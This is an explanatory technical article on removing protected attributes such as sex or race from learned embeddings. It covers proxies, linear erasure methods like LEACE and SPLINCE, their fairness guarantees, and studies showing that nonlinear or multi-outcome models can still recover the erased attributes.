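# Removing protected attributes from learned representations when they are entangled with legitimate features

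## Protected attributes, proxies and learned representations

A machine-learning model can turn a text, an image or a record into a list of numbers, called a learned representation or embedding, that other models use to make predictions. When the record describes a person, the list usually reveals traits such as sex, race or age, even if nobody entered them. Discrimination law restricts treating people differently based on these traits, which are called protected attributes. The same numbers also carry information that a decision-maker may lawfully use, such as a job applicant's skills. Concept erasure methods alter a representation so that later models can no longer predict a chosen attribute from it, and their users hope to preserve the lawful information.

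A denotes the protected attribute, Y the task label (what the decision-maker is entitled to predict, such as qualification for a job), X the representation, and X′ the representation after erasure.

### How a file becomes a prediction

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), for example, studied 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*. They used an OpenAI embedding model to convert each applicant's résumé, transcripts, letters of recommendation and short essays into four lists of numbers, one for each type of document, and kept the first 250 numbers of each list. With a few structured fields added, roughly 1,000 numbers represented each applicant.

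No single number in such a row has a meaning a person could name, but similar texts get similar rows. Texts can count as similar for unexpected reasons. *What is in a name?* (2025) found that embedding models can place two stories closer together for sharing characters' names than for sharing a plot.

A later model predicts from the row. In the simplest case, it computes a weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, with one weight for each number. Admissions officers had scored every applicant from 4 to 20 points. Isley and colleagues chose the weights that best reproduced these scores on one part of the files, then applied them to other files. Ranking applicants by the sum and admitting the top fifth gives a simple admissions policy.

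### Why deleting the column does not delete the trait

The researchers left gender out of the inputs, because a deployed admissions model probably could not lawfully include it. They then fitted a second linear model to the text embeddings to predict each applicant's self-reported gender. Its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.996. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case (here, a man) above a random negative one (a woman), with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. When the researchers obscured names, pronouns and other gendered words before embedding the files, the AUROC fell to 0.813, still far above chance.

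Many faint signals survive such editing. The textbook chapter *Classification* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) uses browsing histories as an example. Visiting pinterest.com had only a small correlation with being female in the United States, but a browsing history contains many visits with similarly weak correlations, and together they make gender predictable. Suppose that each feature differs between men and women by a tenth of a standard deviation, and that the features are independent. One feature then predicts sex correctly 52% of the time, a hundred features 69% of the time, and a thousand 94% of the time. Real features overlap, so accuracy rises more slowly, but a model without the "sex" column can often infer sex from the remaining features.

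Medical images show the same pattern. According to *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, models could predict patients' race from mammograms with an AUROC of 0.81, while breast density and age together gave only 0.61, so density and age explain only part of the signal. A human reviewer also can't check by eye whether the trait has been removed. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, a linear model using the internal features of a chest X-ray system predicted sex, age and race better than three experienced radiologists did on 480 images.

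A proxy is a feature, or combination of features, that can stand in for a protected attribute. Some proxies are almost exact. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset from the 1994 US census in which all but one of the 19,716 people with the entry "husband" are male. A postcode is a looser proxy for ethnicity, and works only where neighbourhoods are segregated. Some features are proxies only in combination. If a school took only boys until a certain year, attendance alone may be a weak predictor of a person's sex, but attendance and age together identify the men who went there before that year.

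Legal definitions of a proxy can be just as broad. The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) defines a proxy as "a characteristic or category closely correlated with a basis protected by the Act", but does not set a numerical threshold for "closely".

### Probes, linear and nonlinear

The model that Isley and colleagues trained to predict gender was a probe, a model used only to test what can be predicted from a representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes the usual procedure. The researcher gives the probe representations with known labels, compares its predictions with those labels, adjusts its weights, and repeats until the error stops falling. If the error stays high, this probe could not predict the labels from the representations, but a different kind of probe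 might.

A representation can completely hide a protected attribute from a linear predictor and still fully reveal it to a nonlinear one. A linear predictor can only compute a weighted sum like the one above, while a nonlinear predictor, such as a decision tree or a neural network, can also apply thresholds and combine features. Suppose a representation is a single number, which is −1 for half the men, +1 for the other half, and 0 for every woman. The average is 0 for both sexes, and no weight on that number will help a linear predictor tell them apart. A nonlinear predictor can identify everyone's sex correctly by checking whether the number is far from zero.

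### Entanglement in a population of 1,000 applicants

A further difficulty would remain even with perfect tools. For example, in an invented pool of 1,000 job applicants, half are men and half are women, and the men are more often qualified.

| | Men (A = 1) | Women (A = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified (Y = 1) | 300 | 150 | 450 |
| Not qualified (Y = 0) | 200 | 350 | 550 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

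Sex and qualification are entangled here: a statistical association links them, so each partly reveals the other. The measure of this association is the difference between the two groups' qualification rates:

β = P(Y=1 | A=1) − P(Y=1 | A=0) = 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3

β runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when the task label carries no information about the attribute. Guessing "man" for every qualified applicant and "woman" for the rest is correct for 300 men and 350 women, or 65% of the applicants, compared with 50% by chance. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) give a general formula for the best AUROC achievable from the task label alone, 0.5 + |β|/2, which is also 0.65 here. A representation that conveys qualification perfectly must therefore reveal sex at least that well, whatever else an engineer removes.

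Real associations can be much stronger. In 19,237 chest X-rays that He and colleagues studied, 88% of patients with a chest tube had a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without a tube. That gives a β of about 0.77, and the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of about 0.89.

He and colleagues separate this unavoidable inference from conditional leakage, which is what a representation reveals about A beyond what Y reveals. If a probe can distinguish the 300 men from the 150 women among the qualified applicants, the representation contains information about sex beyond what qualification reveals. The two are harder to separate in practice, because legitimate information is rarely a single yes or no. Isley and colleagues also built a representation from 396 measures that admissions staff considered relevant, leaving out demographics. It still predicted gender with an AUROC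 of 0.617, which is far below 0.996 but above chance.

The example also assumes that the label is accurate. Real task labels often record past human judgements, and if assessors underrated women, part of β is due to their prejudice. We cannot tell from β alone how large that part is, because β measures only how strongly the two variables are associated in a given population, whatever the reason.

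Two common fairness standards diverge when β is not zero. Independence, or demographic parity, requires predictions to have the same distribution in every protected group. An employer who selects 225 men and 225 women satisfies independence, but must select some unqualified women to do so. Separation, or equalized odds, requires predictions to have the same distribution in every protected group among people with the same task label. An employer who selects 80% of the qualified and 10% of the unqualified people in each group satisfies separation, but selects 260 men and 155 women.

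*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) connects these standards to representations. If X has the same distribution for men and women, then every decision that depends on X alone satisfies independence. If X has the same distribution for men and women with the same task label, every such decision satisfies separation. Anyone who designs an eraser therefore chooses between the two standards, even if unintentionally.

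### Information, use and outcome

Arguments about erasure often conflate three questions: whether the attribute can be read from the representation, whether a decision uses it, and whether outcomes differ between groups. In the population above, these questions can easily have different answers. Suppose an employer's files list sex, but the employer hires on a test score alone. If the test is perfect, the employer hires 300 men and 150 women, so outcomes differ even though the decision did not use sex. Another employer, who hires the best 225 men and the best 225 women, uses sex and selects both groups at the same rate.

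Weerts and colleagues call the first two matters proxy capacity and proxy use. They note that photographs of faces can reveal skin colour, but this does not mean that every face-recognition system uses that capacity to anyone's disadvantage. A probe measures only proxy capacity. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that it remained unclear how to establish whether a model uses such information. The usual approach is to intervene, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends removing or changing the information and checking whether later computations change as expected.

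A drop in accuracy after erasure has two possible explanations. The classifier may have relied on an attribute such as age as a shortcut to the diagnosis, or the disease may alter the image in the same way that ageing does, so that erasing age also erases signs of disease. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, tells the two apart by pairing each sick patient with a healthy one of similar age and the same sex. Age and sex no longer predict the diagnosis within the pairs, so erasing them should reduce accuracy only if their effects on the image overlap with those of the disease.

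The chest X-ray features in Sharma's experiments revealed sex with an AUROC of 0.99. For an enlarged heart, a small loss from erasure survived when Sharma matched patients on age alone, and vanished after matching on sex as well, which points to a classifier that had used sex. For fluid around the lungs, matching on age alone removed about 95% of the loss. Sex was equally readable in both tasks, then, and only one of the classifiers showed a clear sign of using it. (The test cannot detect effects smaller than 0.005 in AUROC, so slight use could have escaped it.)

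Readable information can be harmful. Isley and colleagues deliberately corrupted their admissions scores, raising men's by b points on average and lowering women's by the same amount. They measured the model's use of gender by comparing its predictions for male and female versions of the same file. By their derivation, the corruption widens the gap between the two predictions by 2b multiplied by a factor for how strongly the representation reflects the change of gender. That factor was 0.91 for the ordinary embeddings, so a b of one point widens the gap by about 1.8 points. At a b of 2.5, almost no women remained in the top fifth. If the representation had not reflected the change at all, the corruption would have added nothing to the gap. Parikh and colleagues are right that readability does not by itself explain unfairness, but it does allow prejudice in the labels to affect the predictions.

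Discrimination law has two main kinds of rules, covering the use of protected attributes and the outcomes of decisions. In EU and UK law, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably on grounds of a protected attribute, generally with no defence of justification. Its US counterpart, disparate treatment, depends on intent or explicit classification. Indirect discrimination, called disparate impact in the United States, occurs when a neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification.

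Supporters of linear erasure argue that it provides a provable guarantee and does little damage to the rest of the representation. Critics reply that nonlinear models can still recover the attribute. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that a classifier recovered gender from word embeddings with 96.3% accuracy after the linear eraser LEACE, against roughly 53% after some nonlinear erasers. He and colleagues argue that entanglement limits every eraser, because when β is not zero, completely removing the attribute A either destroys the information about the label Y or leaves A readable among people with the same label. Legal scholars disagree about when a proxy counts as the protected trait itself and when only its effects matter, and there is also an ethical dispute about which information should be removed.

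## The case for linear erasure

Linear erasure aims to edit a representation so that no linear predictor can guess the protected attribute better than a constant guess would, though it may not remove the attribute completely. The best methods provably achieve this. They compute the edit from a formula, change the representation as little as possible while meeting the guarantee, and leave the model that produced it unchanged. An employer who buys embeddings from a supplier can therefore use these methods without retraining the supplier's model.

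Linear predictors are also common where decisions are made. Many neural classifiers end in a weighted sum of internal features, and the admissions model described earlier was just a weighted sum.

### From hand-picked directions to a single projection

The main alternative in the 2010s was adversarial training. One network learns the task while a second tries to predict the protected attribute from the first network's representation, and training penalises the first whenever the second succeeds. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) describes such networks as very hard to train. It adds that new classifiers of the same design can often recover an attribute that seemed hidden, as Elazar and Goldberg showed in 2018.

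Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues took a geometric approach to word embeddings in 2016. They subtracted the embedding of "she" from that of "he", did the same for other gendered pairs, and treated the main directions of these differences as gender. They then removed those directions from the embeddings of words that ought to be neutral. The method depends on people guessing which directions encode gender, and Ravfogel and colleagues found that gender was spread over dozens to hundreds of them.

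Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP) uses data to find the directions that encode a protected attribute. It trains a linear probe for the attribute, deletes the direction the probe relies on, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats until no probe does better than guessing the larger group. On common English words, a linear classifier at first separated male-leaning from female-leaning words perfectly. Its accuracy fell to 54.4% after ten rounds and 49.3% after 35, whereas deleting ten hand-picked directions left it at 80.7%. The words also kept their meanings. On one standard test, the correlation between the embeddings' similarity scores and human judgements rose from 0.373 to 0.489.

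INLP's weakness is that it can need many rounds, each of which deletes a dimension. On biographies embedded with BERT, a language model that represents each text as 768 numbers, INLP ran for 300 rounds, and accuracy at predicting a person's profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

Later methods needed to remove far fewer directions. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, removed only the direction between the two groups' averages. This method, Mean Projection, hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the nearest neighbours of fewer words. Relaxed Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure (RLACE, 2022) finds a projection by training it against a linear predictor of the attribute. Spectral Attribute Removal (SAL, 2023) removes the leading directions of the covariance between the representation and the attribute. For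 a binary attribute, SAL and Mean Projection are the same method, as Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) point out in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*.

### Why equal averages are enough

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why one direction can be enough. Their theorem states that a representation is linearly guarded if and only if its average is the same in every protected group. For a binary attribute, each number X′ᵢ in the erased representation satisfies

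Cov(X′ᵢ, A) = p(1 − p) × (E[X′ᵢ | A=1] − E[X′ᵢ | A=0])

where p is the share of people with A = 1. Both groups have members, so p(1 − p) is not zero, and the covariance vanishes exactly when the two averages agree. An engineer therefore has a simple target, Cov(X′, A) = 0.

One half of the proof shows that if men and women have the same average row, no linear predictor can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. The usual training losses (squared error, log loss) are convex, so a group's average loss is never lower than the loss at the group's average score. Because a linear predictor's score is a weighted sum, the average score of the men is the score of the men's average row, and the same holds for women. Both groups therefore have the same average score, c, and guessing c for everybody does at least as well as the predictor.

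The other half of the proof shows that when the averages differ, a linear predictor can always beat the best constant guess. At the constant guess, the slope of the log loss along the direction in which the averages differ is proportional to the difference, so adding a small weight with the right sign along that direction lowers the loss.

Every weighted sum of X′ therefore has the same average for men and women, even if someone fitted the weights to prejudiced labels. In the admissions study, inflating men's scores in the training data pushed women out of the top fifth. A linear model trained on erased files would give men and women the same average prediction on those files, however large the inflation.

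The theorem does not extend to cut-offs, however. The earlier representation, which is −1 for half the men, +1 for the other half and 0 for every woman, is linearly guarded, but an employer who selects everyone above 0.5 takes half the men and no women.

### How LEACE edits a representation

Many edits equalise the averages. Replacing every row with zeros would do it. LEACE (LEAst-squares Concept Erasure) picks the edit with the smallest mean squared change among affine edits, meaning those that multiply by a fixed matrix and add a constant. For a binary attribute the formula is

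X′ = X − W⁻¹ u uᵀ W (X − μ)

Here μ is the average of X, and W is the whitening matrix Cov(X)^(−1/2). The unit vector u points in the direction of W·Cov(X, A). (If some numbers in X are exact combinations of others, a pseudoinverse takes the place of the inverse.) The computation has three steps:

1. Subtract the average and multiply by W. In these "whitened" coordinates every direction has variance 1, and no two coordinates are correlated.
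2. Measure how far each row lies along u, the only direction that still covaries with the attribute, and remove that component.
3. Multiply by W⁻¹ to return to the original scale, and add the average back.

For an attribute with k categories, LEACE removes at most k − 1 directions.

The whitening step lets LEACE use correlations between features to reduce how much erasure changes the representation. In a small example from Belrose and colleagues, the first feature is +1 or −1 regardless of sex, and the second equals the first plus 1 for men and the first minus 1 for women. The obvious edit sets the second feature to zero, which gives a mean squared change of 2. LEACE instead replaces the second feature with a copy of the first. This removes the information about sex just as completely, but the mean squared change is only 1, because the first feature already contains the legitimate part of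 the second.

Experiments support the claim that linear erasure does little damage. On BERT embeddings of biographies, LEACE reduced the accuracy of linear probes for gender to chance with a small edit. RLACE came close but took about a hundred times as long. With LEACE, accuracy at predicting professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, then recovered to 78.1% after the classifier was refitted.

LEACE's advantage over INLP was larger for part of speech (noun, verb and so on), an attribute with 18 categories. LEACE removed 17 dimensions from BERT's embeddings, while INLP removed 360 and still left the attribute detectable. Erasing part of speech at every layer of LLaMA 7B, a language model, raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. Guessing from word frequencies alone would give an error of 2.90. Part of the increase is unavoidable because part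 of speech helps predict the next word, but SAL did much more harm than LEACE while erasing the same attribute.

An edit that minimizes the average change can still change some rows a lot. In a few layers of some models, repeated LEACE edits made the embeddings grow without limit, and stopping this required blending LEACE with SAL's more conservative projection.

Others have since used LEACE outside fairness. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) reports that erasing a document's source or language made embeddings more useful for comparing documents, especially when the unwanted feature dominated the embedding. Erasure based on principal components, which is closer to the 2016 approach, gave less consistent gains and badly degraded performance on a general benchmark. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, use LEACE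 to measure how far a representation relies on shared information for two concepts. They erase one concept and record how much harder the other becomes to predict.

LEACE needs people's protected attributes only during fitting, so an employer could fit the eraser on past applicants who disclosed their sex and then apply it to new applicants who did not. If the attribute is known for everyone, a variant called Oracle LEACE makes an even smaller edit by shifting each group's average to the overall average.

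### A two-dimensional example

Suppose that two numbers represent each of the 1,000 applicants introduced earlier, of whom half are men and 45% are qualified. Suppose also that the numbers are already whitened, so W is the identity matrix and the first and third steps change nothing. Their covariances with sex and qualification are

Cov(X, A) = (0.16, 0.12)  and  Cov(X, Y) = (0.20, 0)

With equal numbers of men and women, p(1 − p) is 0.25, so men average 0.64 higher than women on the first number and 0.48 higher on the second. Only the first number covaries with qualification.

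The length of Cov(X, A) is √(0.16² + 0.12²) = 0.20, and dividing by it gives the direction to erase, u = (0.8, 0.6). For each applicant, LEACE computes 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂ and subtracts that multiple of u. As a matrix, the edit is

I − uuᵀ = [ 0.36  −0.48 ; −0.48  0.64 ]

The erasure map sends Cov(X, A) to (0, 0), so the group averages now agree. It sends Cov(X, Y) to (0.072, −0.096), so the linear task signal, measured by the length of this vector, falls from 0.20 to 0.12.

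How much of the linear signal for qualification is lost depends on the angle between the two covariances. Here the cosine of that angle is 0.8, so erasure removes a component with 80% of the signal's length and leaves a perpendicular component with 60% of it. Erasure would have removed none of the linear signal if the covariances had been perpendicular, and all of it if they had been parallel. The share of variance in qualification that the best linear predictor explains is proportional to the square of the signal's length, so it falls from about 16% to 6%.

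The same calculation describes steering, in which engineers change a model's behaviour by adding or subtracting a direction in its internal activations. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering used for erasure is the special case of LEACE in which the data are centred and whitened, as they are here.

### Preserving the task signal

LEACE takes no account of Y. It keeps the total change small and treats all information alike, whether or not an employer needs it. Holstege and colleagues added a second requirement, that the covariance with the task label should stay exactly as it was:

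Cov(X′, A) = 0  and  Cov(X′, Y) = Cov(X, Y)

SPLINCE, first circulated as SPLICE, removes a representation's covariance with the protected attribute while preserving its covariance with the task label. It makes the smallest change of any edit that does both. A solution exists unless the two covariances are parallel, in which case no edit could remove one and keep the other.

In the two-dimensional example, SPLINCE replaces the first number with x₁ − (4/3)x₂ and the second with zero. The result compares with LEACE as follows.

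| | Original | After LEACE | After SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance with sex | (0.16, 0.12) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Covariance with qualification | (0.20, 0) | (0.072, −0.096) | (0.20, 0) |
| Length of the task signal | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Mean squared change | 0 | 1 | 2.78 |
| Variance in qualification explained by a refitted linear model | 16% | 6% | 6% |

A refitted model predicts qualification no better after SPLINCE than after LEACE. Both methods leave one usable number per applicant, t = 0.6x₁ − 0.8x₂. LEACE keeps t at its original scale, while SPLINCE divides it by 0.6. This division increases t's covariance with qualification, which makes SPLINCE seem to recover the whole task signal, but it also increases t's spread by the same factor. A linear model can cancel the change of scale with a smaller weight.

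Holstege and colleagues prove that if any two projections have the same kernel, meaning they delete the same directions, then a linear or logistic regression refit after each will make identical predictions for every person. This requires a loss with a unique minimum and no penalty on large weights. The predictions match because an invertible linear map connects the two erased datasets, so any weights that work on one have an exact equivalent on the other. LEACE, SAL and SPLINCE all have the same kernel. An employer who plans to refit an ordinary regression can therefore choose whichever is most convenient, but none of them will reduce the loss of task signal.

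The choice does matter in two common situations. The first is when engineers penalise large weights (regularisation) to stop a model from fitting noise. SPLINCE's larger scale then helps, because the model can use t with a smaller weight and so incurs a smaller penalty. The second is when nobody refits the model, as with a large language model whose final layer is too expensive to retrain. The old weights are then applied to the projected inputs, so the predictions depend on where the projection has put the remaining information.

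SPLINCE can be the worse choice in this second case. Suppose the employer fitted a least-squares model before erasure that predicts qualification as 0.20x₁ plus a constant. After LEACE, the same model computes 0.12t plus the constant, which happens to be the best linear prediction still available. After SPLINCE, it computes 0.33t plus the constant and overstates every difference between applicants almost threefold, so its squared error is larger than that of a constant guess. The ranking of applicants is the same after either method. In experiments on frozen Llama models, SPLINCE preserved factual gender information better than LEACE, but Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of when to expect this and that the method sometimes fails in a network's middle layers.

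### From equal averages to equal selection rates

Employers select people, so a guarantee about average scores is of limited use to them. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, prove a guarantee about decisions. Suppose the two groups are equally large and no linear classifier, whatever its cut-off, can predict A from X′ with accuracy more than ε above 50%. Then the independence gap is at most 4ε for any yes-or-no decision made by comparing a weighted sum of X′ with a cut-off.

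The gap is the sum of two differences between the groups, one in the rate of yes decisions and one in the rate of no decisions. These differences are always equal in size, so if the gap is at most 4ε, selection rates can differ by at most 2ε. For example, if the best linear classifier correctly identifies applicants' sex 52% of the time in a balanced pool, no linear hiring rule can select men and women at rates more than 4 percentage points apart.

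The proof turns the hiring rule into a probe. If the rule selects men more often than women by a margin D, then guessing "man" for everyone it selects and "woman" for everyone else is correct with probability ½ + D/2 in a balanced pool. This guessing rule is itself a linear classifier, so its accuracy cannot exceed ½ + ε, and D cannot exceed 2ε.

The guarantee can hold even when sex and qualification are related. It covers the pool of 1,000 applicants, where two-thirds of the qualified are men, because half of all applicants are men. It does not cover an unbalanced pool. If 90% of applicants are men and a rule selects 80% of the men and 20% of the women, guessing that those selected are men and the rest are women is right 80% of the time. Always guessing "man" is right 90% of the time, so the rule appears to reveal nothing about sex even though selection rates differ by 60 percentage points.

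LEACE also doesn't guarantee a small ε, because equal averages don't ensure low accuracy. In the example with −1, 0 and +1, the averages are equal, but a cut-off at 0.5 identifies sex correctly for 75% of applicants. ε is therefore at least 0.25, and the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Equal averages do ensure low accuracy when the groups' scores have the same shape and spread, for instance when X′ is normally distributed with the same covariance matrix for men and women. Otherwise, an engineer has to measure ε after erasure.

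"Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications" also tests the idea on people whose data was not used to fit the eraser. It erases gender from BERT embeddings of biographies with RLACE, then trains linear classifiers to distinguish between the two professions in each of 15 random pairs. Their predictions revealed little about gender. Classifiers built deliberately to leak gender revealed more, though less than the original embeddings did. The result applies only to decisions with two outcomes, and the paper shows that it fails for a model that chooses among several.

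### What happens on new data

The equal-means guarantee holds exactly for the records the engineer used to fit the eraser. A linear probe trained on those same records will have an AUROC of exactly 0.5, but He and colleagues point out that this is true by construction, so the result provides no evidence about other people. For new people, the group means will differ slightly because the engineer estimated the direction u from a sample.

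He et al. derive the size of the remaining difference. When the original signal is strong, the squared gap between the group averages (in whitened coordinates) is proportional to d/n, where d is the number of values in the representation and n is the number of people in the fitting sample. A trait that was very easy to read therefore leaves no larger a gap than one that was moderately easy to read. With 768 values and 100,000 people, d/n is below 0.01. The admissions study had roughly 1,000 values and 1,112 applicants, so d/n was near 0.9. An eraser fitted on those files could meet its guarantee and still leave a substantial gap among the next year's applicants, unless the university first shortened the representation.

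Even a very large sample helps only if the people an eraser is used on resemble those it was fitted on. Ravfogel and colleagues assume that both groups come from the same distribution, which they admit is hard to achieve in practice, and they warn that there are "no magic guarantees". A firm that fits an eraser on engineers and then uses it on nurses has no proof that it will work.

The model that produces the representation must also stay fixed. If training continues after an engineer fits the eraser, the network can move information about the attribute into directions the eraser does not remove. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) addresses this by refitting the LEACE projections every five passes through the training data, to keep up with changes in the representation. An employer whose supplier updates its embedding model would likewise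 need to refit the eraser after each update.

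## How an erased attribute can be recovered

Critics of linear erasure say that it hides the protected attribute instead of removing it, because a model that can multiply or compare features may still recover the attribute from the edited representation.

### Four points

Suppose two numbers, x₁ and x₂, represent each job applicant, and each is either 1 or −1. Half the men are at (1, 1) and half at (−1, −1). Half the women are at (1, −1) and half at (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so neither number covaries with sex. The representation is therefore already linearly guarded, and LEACE doesn't change it. But the product x₁x₂ is 1 for every man and −1 for every woman.

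In this example, x₁ and x₂ are each 1 or −1 equally often, and they are equal for men and opposite for women. Neither number is a proxy alone, because half the people with any given value are men. A weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ equals ±(w₁ + w₂) for men and ±(w₁ − w₂) for women, with both signs equally common. A random man therefore outscores a random woman exactly as often as the reverse, so every linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5. A neural network can separate the groups with only two hidden units, max(0, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, −x₁ − x₂), whose total is 2 for men and 0 for women.

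Real representations can contain far more such patterns. The 768 numbers in a BERT embedding have 295,296 squares and pairwise products, and the averages of these can still differ between men and women after LEACE.

If the representation were statistically independent of sex, the data-processing inequality would guarantee that no later computation on it could recover sex. Ravfogel and colleagues point out in their paper on log-linear guardedness that the inequality does not generally hold when "information" means only what a linear model can extract. A later model may therefore recover sex even if a linear probe could not.

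### Choosing among several outcomes

That later model can itself consist of linear scores. A classifier with several possible outcomes usually computes one weighted sum for each and picks the largest. Each sum is linear, but picking the largest is not. For example, an employer might assign the four-point applicants to departments using these scores:

| Department | Score | Who scores highest |
|---|---|---|
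| Engineering | x₁ + x₂ | Men at (1, 1) |
| Personnel | −x₁ + x₂ | Women at (−1, 1) |
| Logistics | −x₁ − x₂ | Men at (−1, −1) |
| Marketing | x₁ − x₂ | Women at (1, −1) |

An applicant at (1, 1) scores 2 for engineering, 0 for personnel and marketing, and −2 for logistics. Every score has the same average for men and women, as linear guardedness requires. The assignment still segregates the departments completely, so an applicant's department reveals their sex.

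Ravfogel and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose flat boundaries divide the representation space into regions, and everyone in a region has the same value of the attribute. Then a linear model with one label per region can reveal the attribute almost perfectly through the label it predicts, even if the representation is linearly guarded. In the proof, each label's weights are the sum of the directions perpendicular to the boundaries, with each direction signed to point towards the label's own region. That label therefore scores highest for the people in that region.

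This construction needs more than two labels. With two labels, picking the larger of two weighted sums is the same as checking whether their difference, which is also a weighted sum, is above zero.

The theorem implies that a network's linear final layer may be able to recover what a linear eraser removed. Earlier work, including the paper that introduced INLP, had argued that it could not. A language model's final layer scores every word in its vocabulary, so picking the highest-scoring word means choosing among thousands of outcomes.

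To see whether this happens with real data, Ravfogel and colleagues used the gender-erased biographies from their two-profession test, which came from the Bias in Bios dataset. They trained two linear classifiers together. The first assigned each biography one of several labels, and the second predicted gender from that label alone. They trained the classifiers to make the labels reveal as much about gender as possible, so the labels did not stand for professions. They tried between 2 and 64 labels, and 4 to 8 were enough to recover gender almost completely.

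The ordinary two-profession classifiers described earlier leaked far less information about gender. The experiment therefore shows that gender was still present in the erased embeddings and could be recovered by comparing a few linear scores, but not that a classifier trained to predict professions would pick it up.

*LEACE* reports how erasing gender affected a classifier that chose among all the professions in the same dataset. For each profession, Belrose and colleagues compared the share of men and the share of women whom the classifier identified correctly. The root-mean-square gap across professions was 0.198 before erasure. It fell to 0.084 when they erased gender and kept the old classifier, but rose to 0.158 when they refitted the classifier on the embeddings after erasure, which undid about two-thirds of the improvement.

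Recovered gender is only one possible explanation for the gap between men and women within a profession. LEACE equalises averages only over all men and all women, so a classifier could treat male and female nurses differently even if it did not have many labels to choose from.

### Early recovery studies

The criticism that erasure only hides an attribute predates LEACE. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined two ways of removing gender from word embeddings. The first, by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016), deletes a hand-picked gender direction. The second, by Zhao and colleagues (2018), trains new embeddings that concentrate gender in one number, which users can drop.

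Gonen and Goldberg observed that most pairs of words stay about as similar after debiasing as they were before. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The researchers took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words and clustered them into two groups by similarity, without using gender labels. After the 2016 method, the clusters matched the words' original leanings 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the leanings of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy after the 2016 method and 96.5% after the 2018 one.

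These results are stronger evidence against the two methods than against linear erasure in general. The clustering algorithm assigns each word to the nearer of two centres, which is a linear rule, so the 2016 method had left plenty of gender information that even a linear model could use. INLP later reduced linear classifiers to chance accuracy on word embeddings. But the point about similarity still applies, because deleting a few directions out of hundreds barely changes most distances between words.

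Adversarial training has a different weakness, which is that a new classifier can sometimes recover an attribute that the adversary cannot. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets while a second network, the adversary, tried to predict the author's race from the first one's representation. (The race labels were estimated from the author's location and dialect.) After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, where chance was 50%. A new classifier with the same design as the adversary, trained on the frozen representation, reached 56.0%.

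An adversary that performs at chance is poor evidence that an attribute has been removed, because a newly trained classifier can still predict the attribute better than chance. Without any adversary, a classifier predicted the attribute with 64.5% accuracy, and adversarial training removed more than half of the excess over chance. In three other combinations of task and trait, new classifiers reached between 57.3% and 63.1% after adversarial training. Using five adversaries at once reduced the leakage of race to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn its main task.

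Part of this finding did not hold up on other data. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), which Elazar co-wrote, re-examined the experiments on age and gender. On held-out tweets from the original collection, new classifiers still identified both traits slightly better than chance, with accuracies of about 53.5%. On tweets, blogs and reviews from other collections, their accuracy mostly fell to around 50%. Even without adversarial training, accuracy for age dropped from 67.9% to about 51% on most other collections. The classifiers had learned patterns specific to the original collection, which would not help anyone identify the age or gender of new writers.

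Barrett and colleagues did not retest the result for race, which had risen to 59.7% on 166,000 unseen tweets from the same source. But their criticism applies to any recovery study. Researchers who claim that an attribute is recoverable should show it on people whom neither the eraser nor the probe has seen.

### Recovery after LEACE

He and colleagues met that standard with CelebA, a public collection of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people. Each photograph has 40 yes-or-no labels, such as whether the person is smiling or has high cheekbones. The researchers chose pairs of labels in advance, treating one as the task and the other as the protected attribute. Of 100 pairs, 85 had enough photographs of every combination of the two labels. Four image models trained in different ways (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE) turned each photograph into 768 numbers.

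The researchers used a fifth of the people for exploratory work and set the rest aside for the main experiment. They then fitted LEACE on one set of people, trained the attackers on a second and tested them on a third. Nobody appeared in more than one set, so an attacker could not succeed by recognising a face.

| Probe for the attribute, after LEACE | Average AUROC, across the four image models |
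|---|---|
| Linear, tested on the data used to fit LEACE | exactly 0.5 |
| Linear, tested on new people | 0.538 to 0.554 |
| Small neural network, tested on new people | 0.863 to 0.903 |

Linear attackers did only slightly better than chance on new people, but the neural networks still recovered the attribute well.

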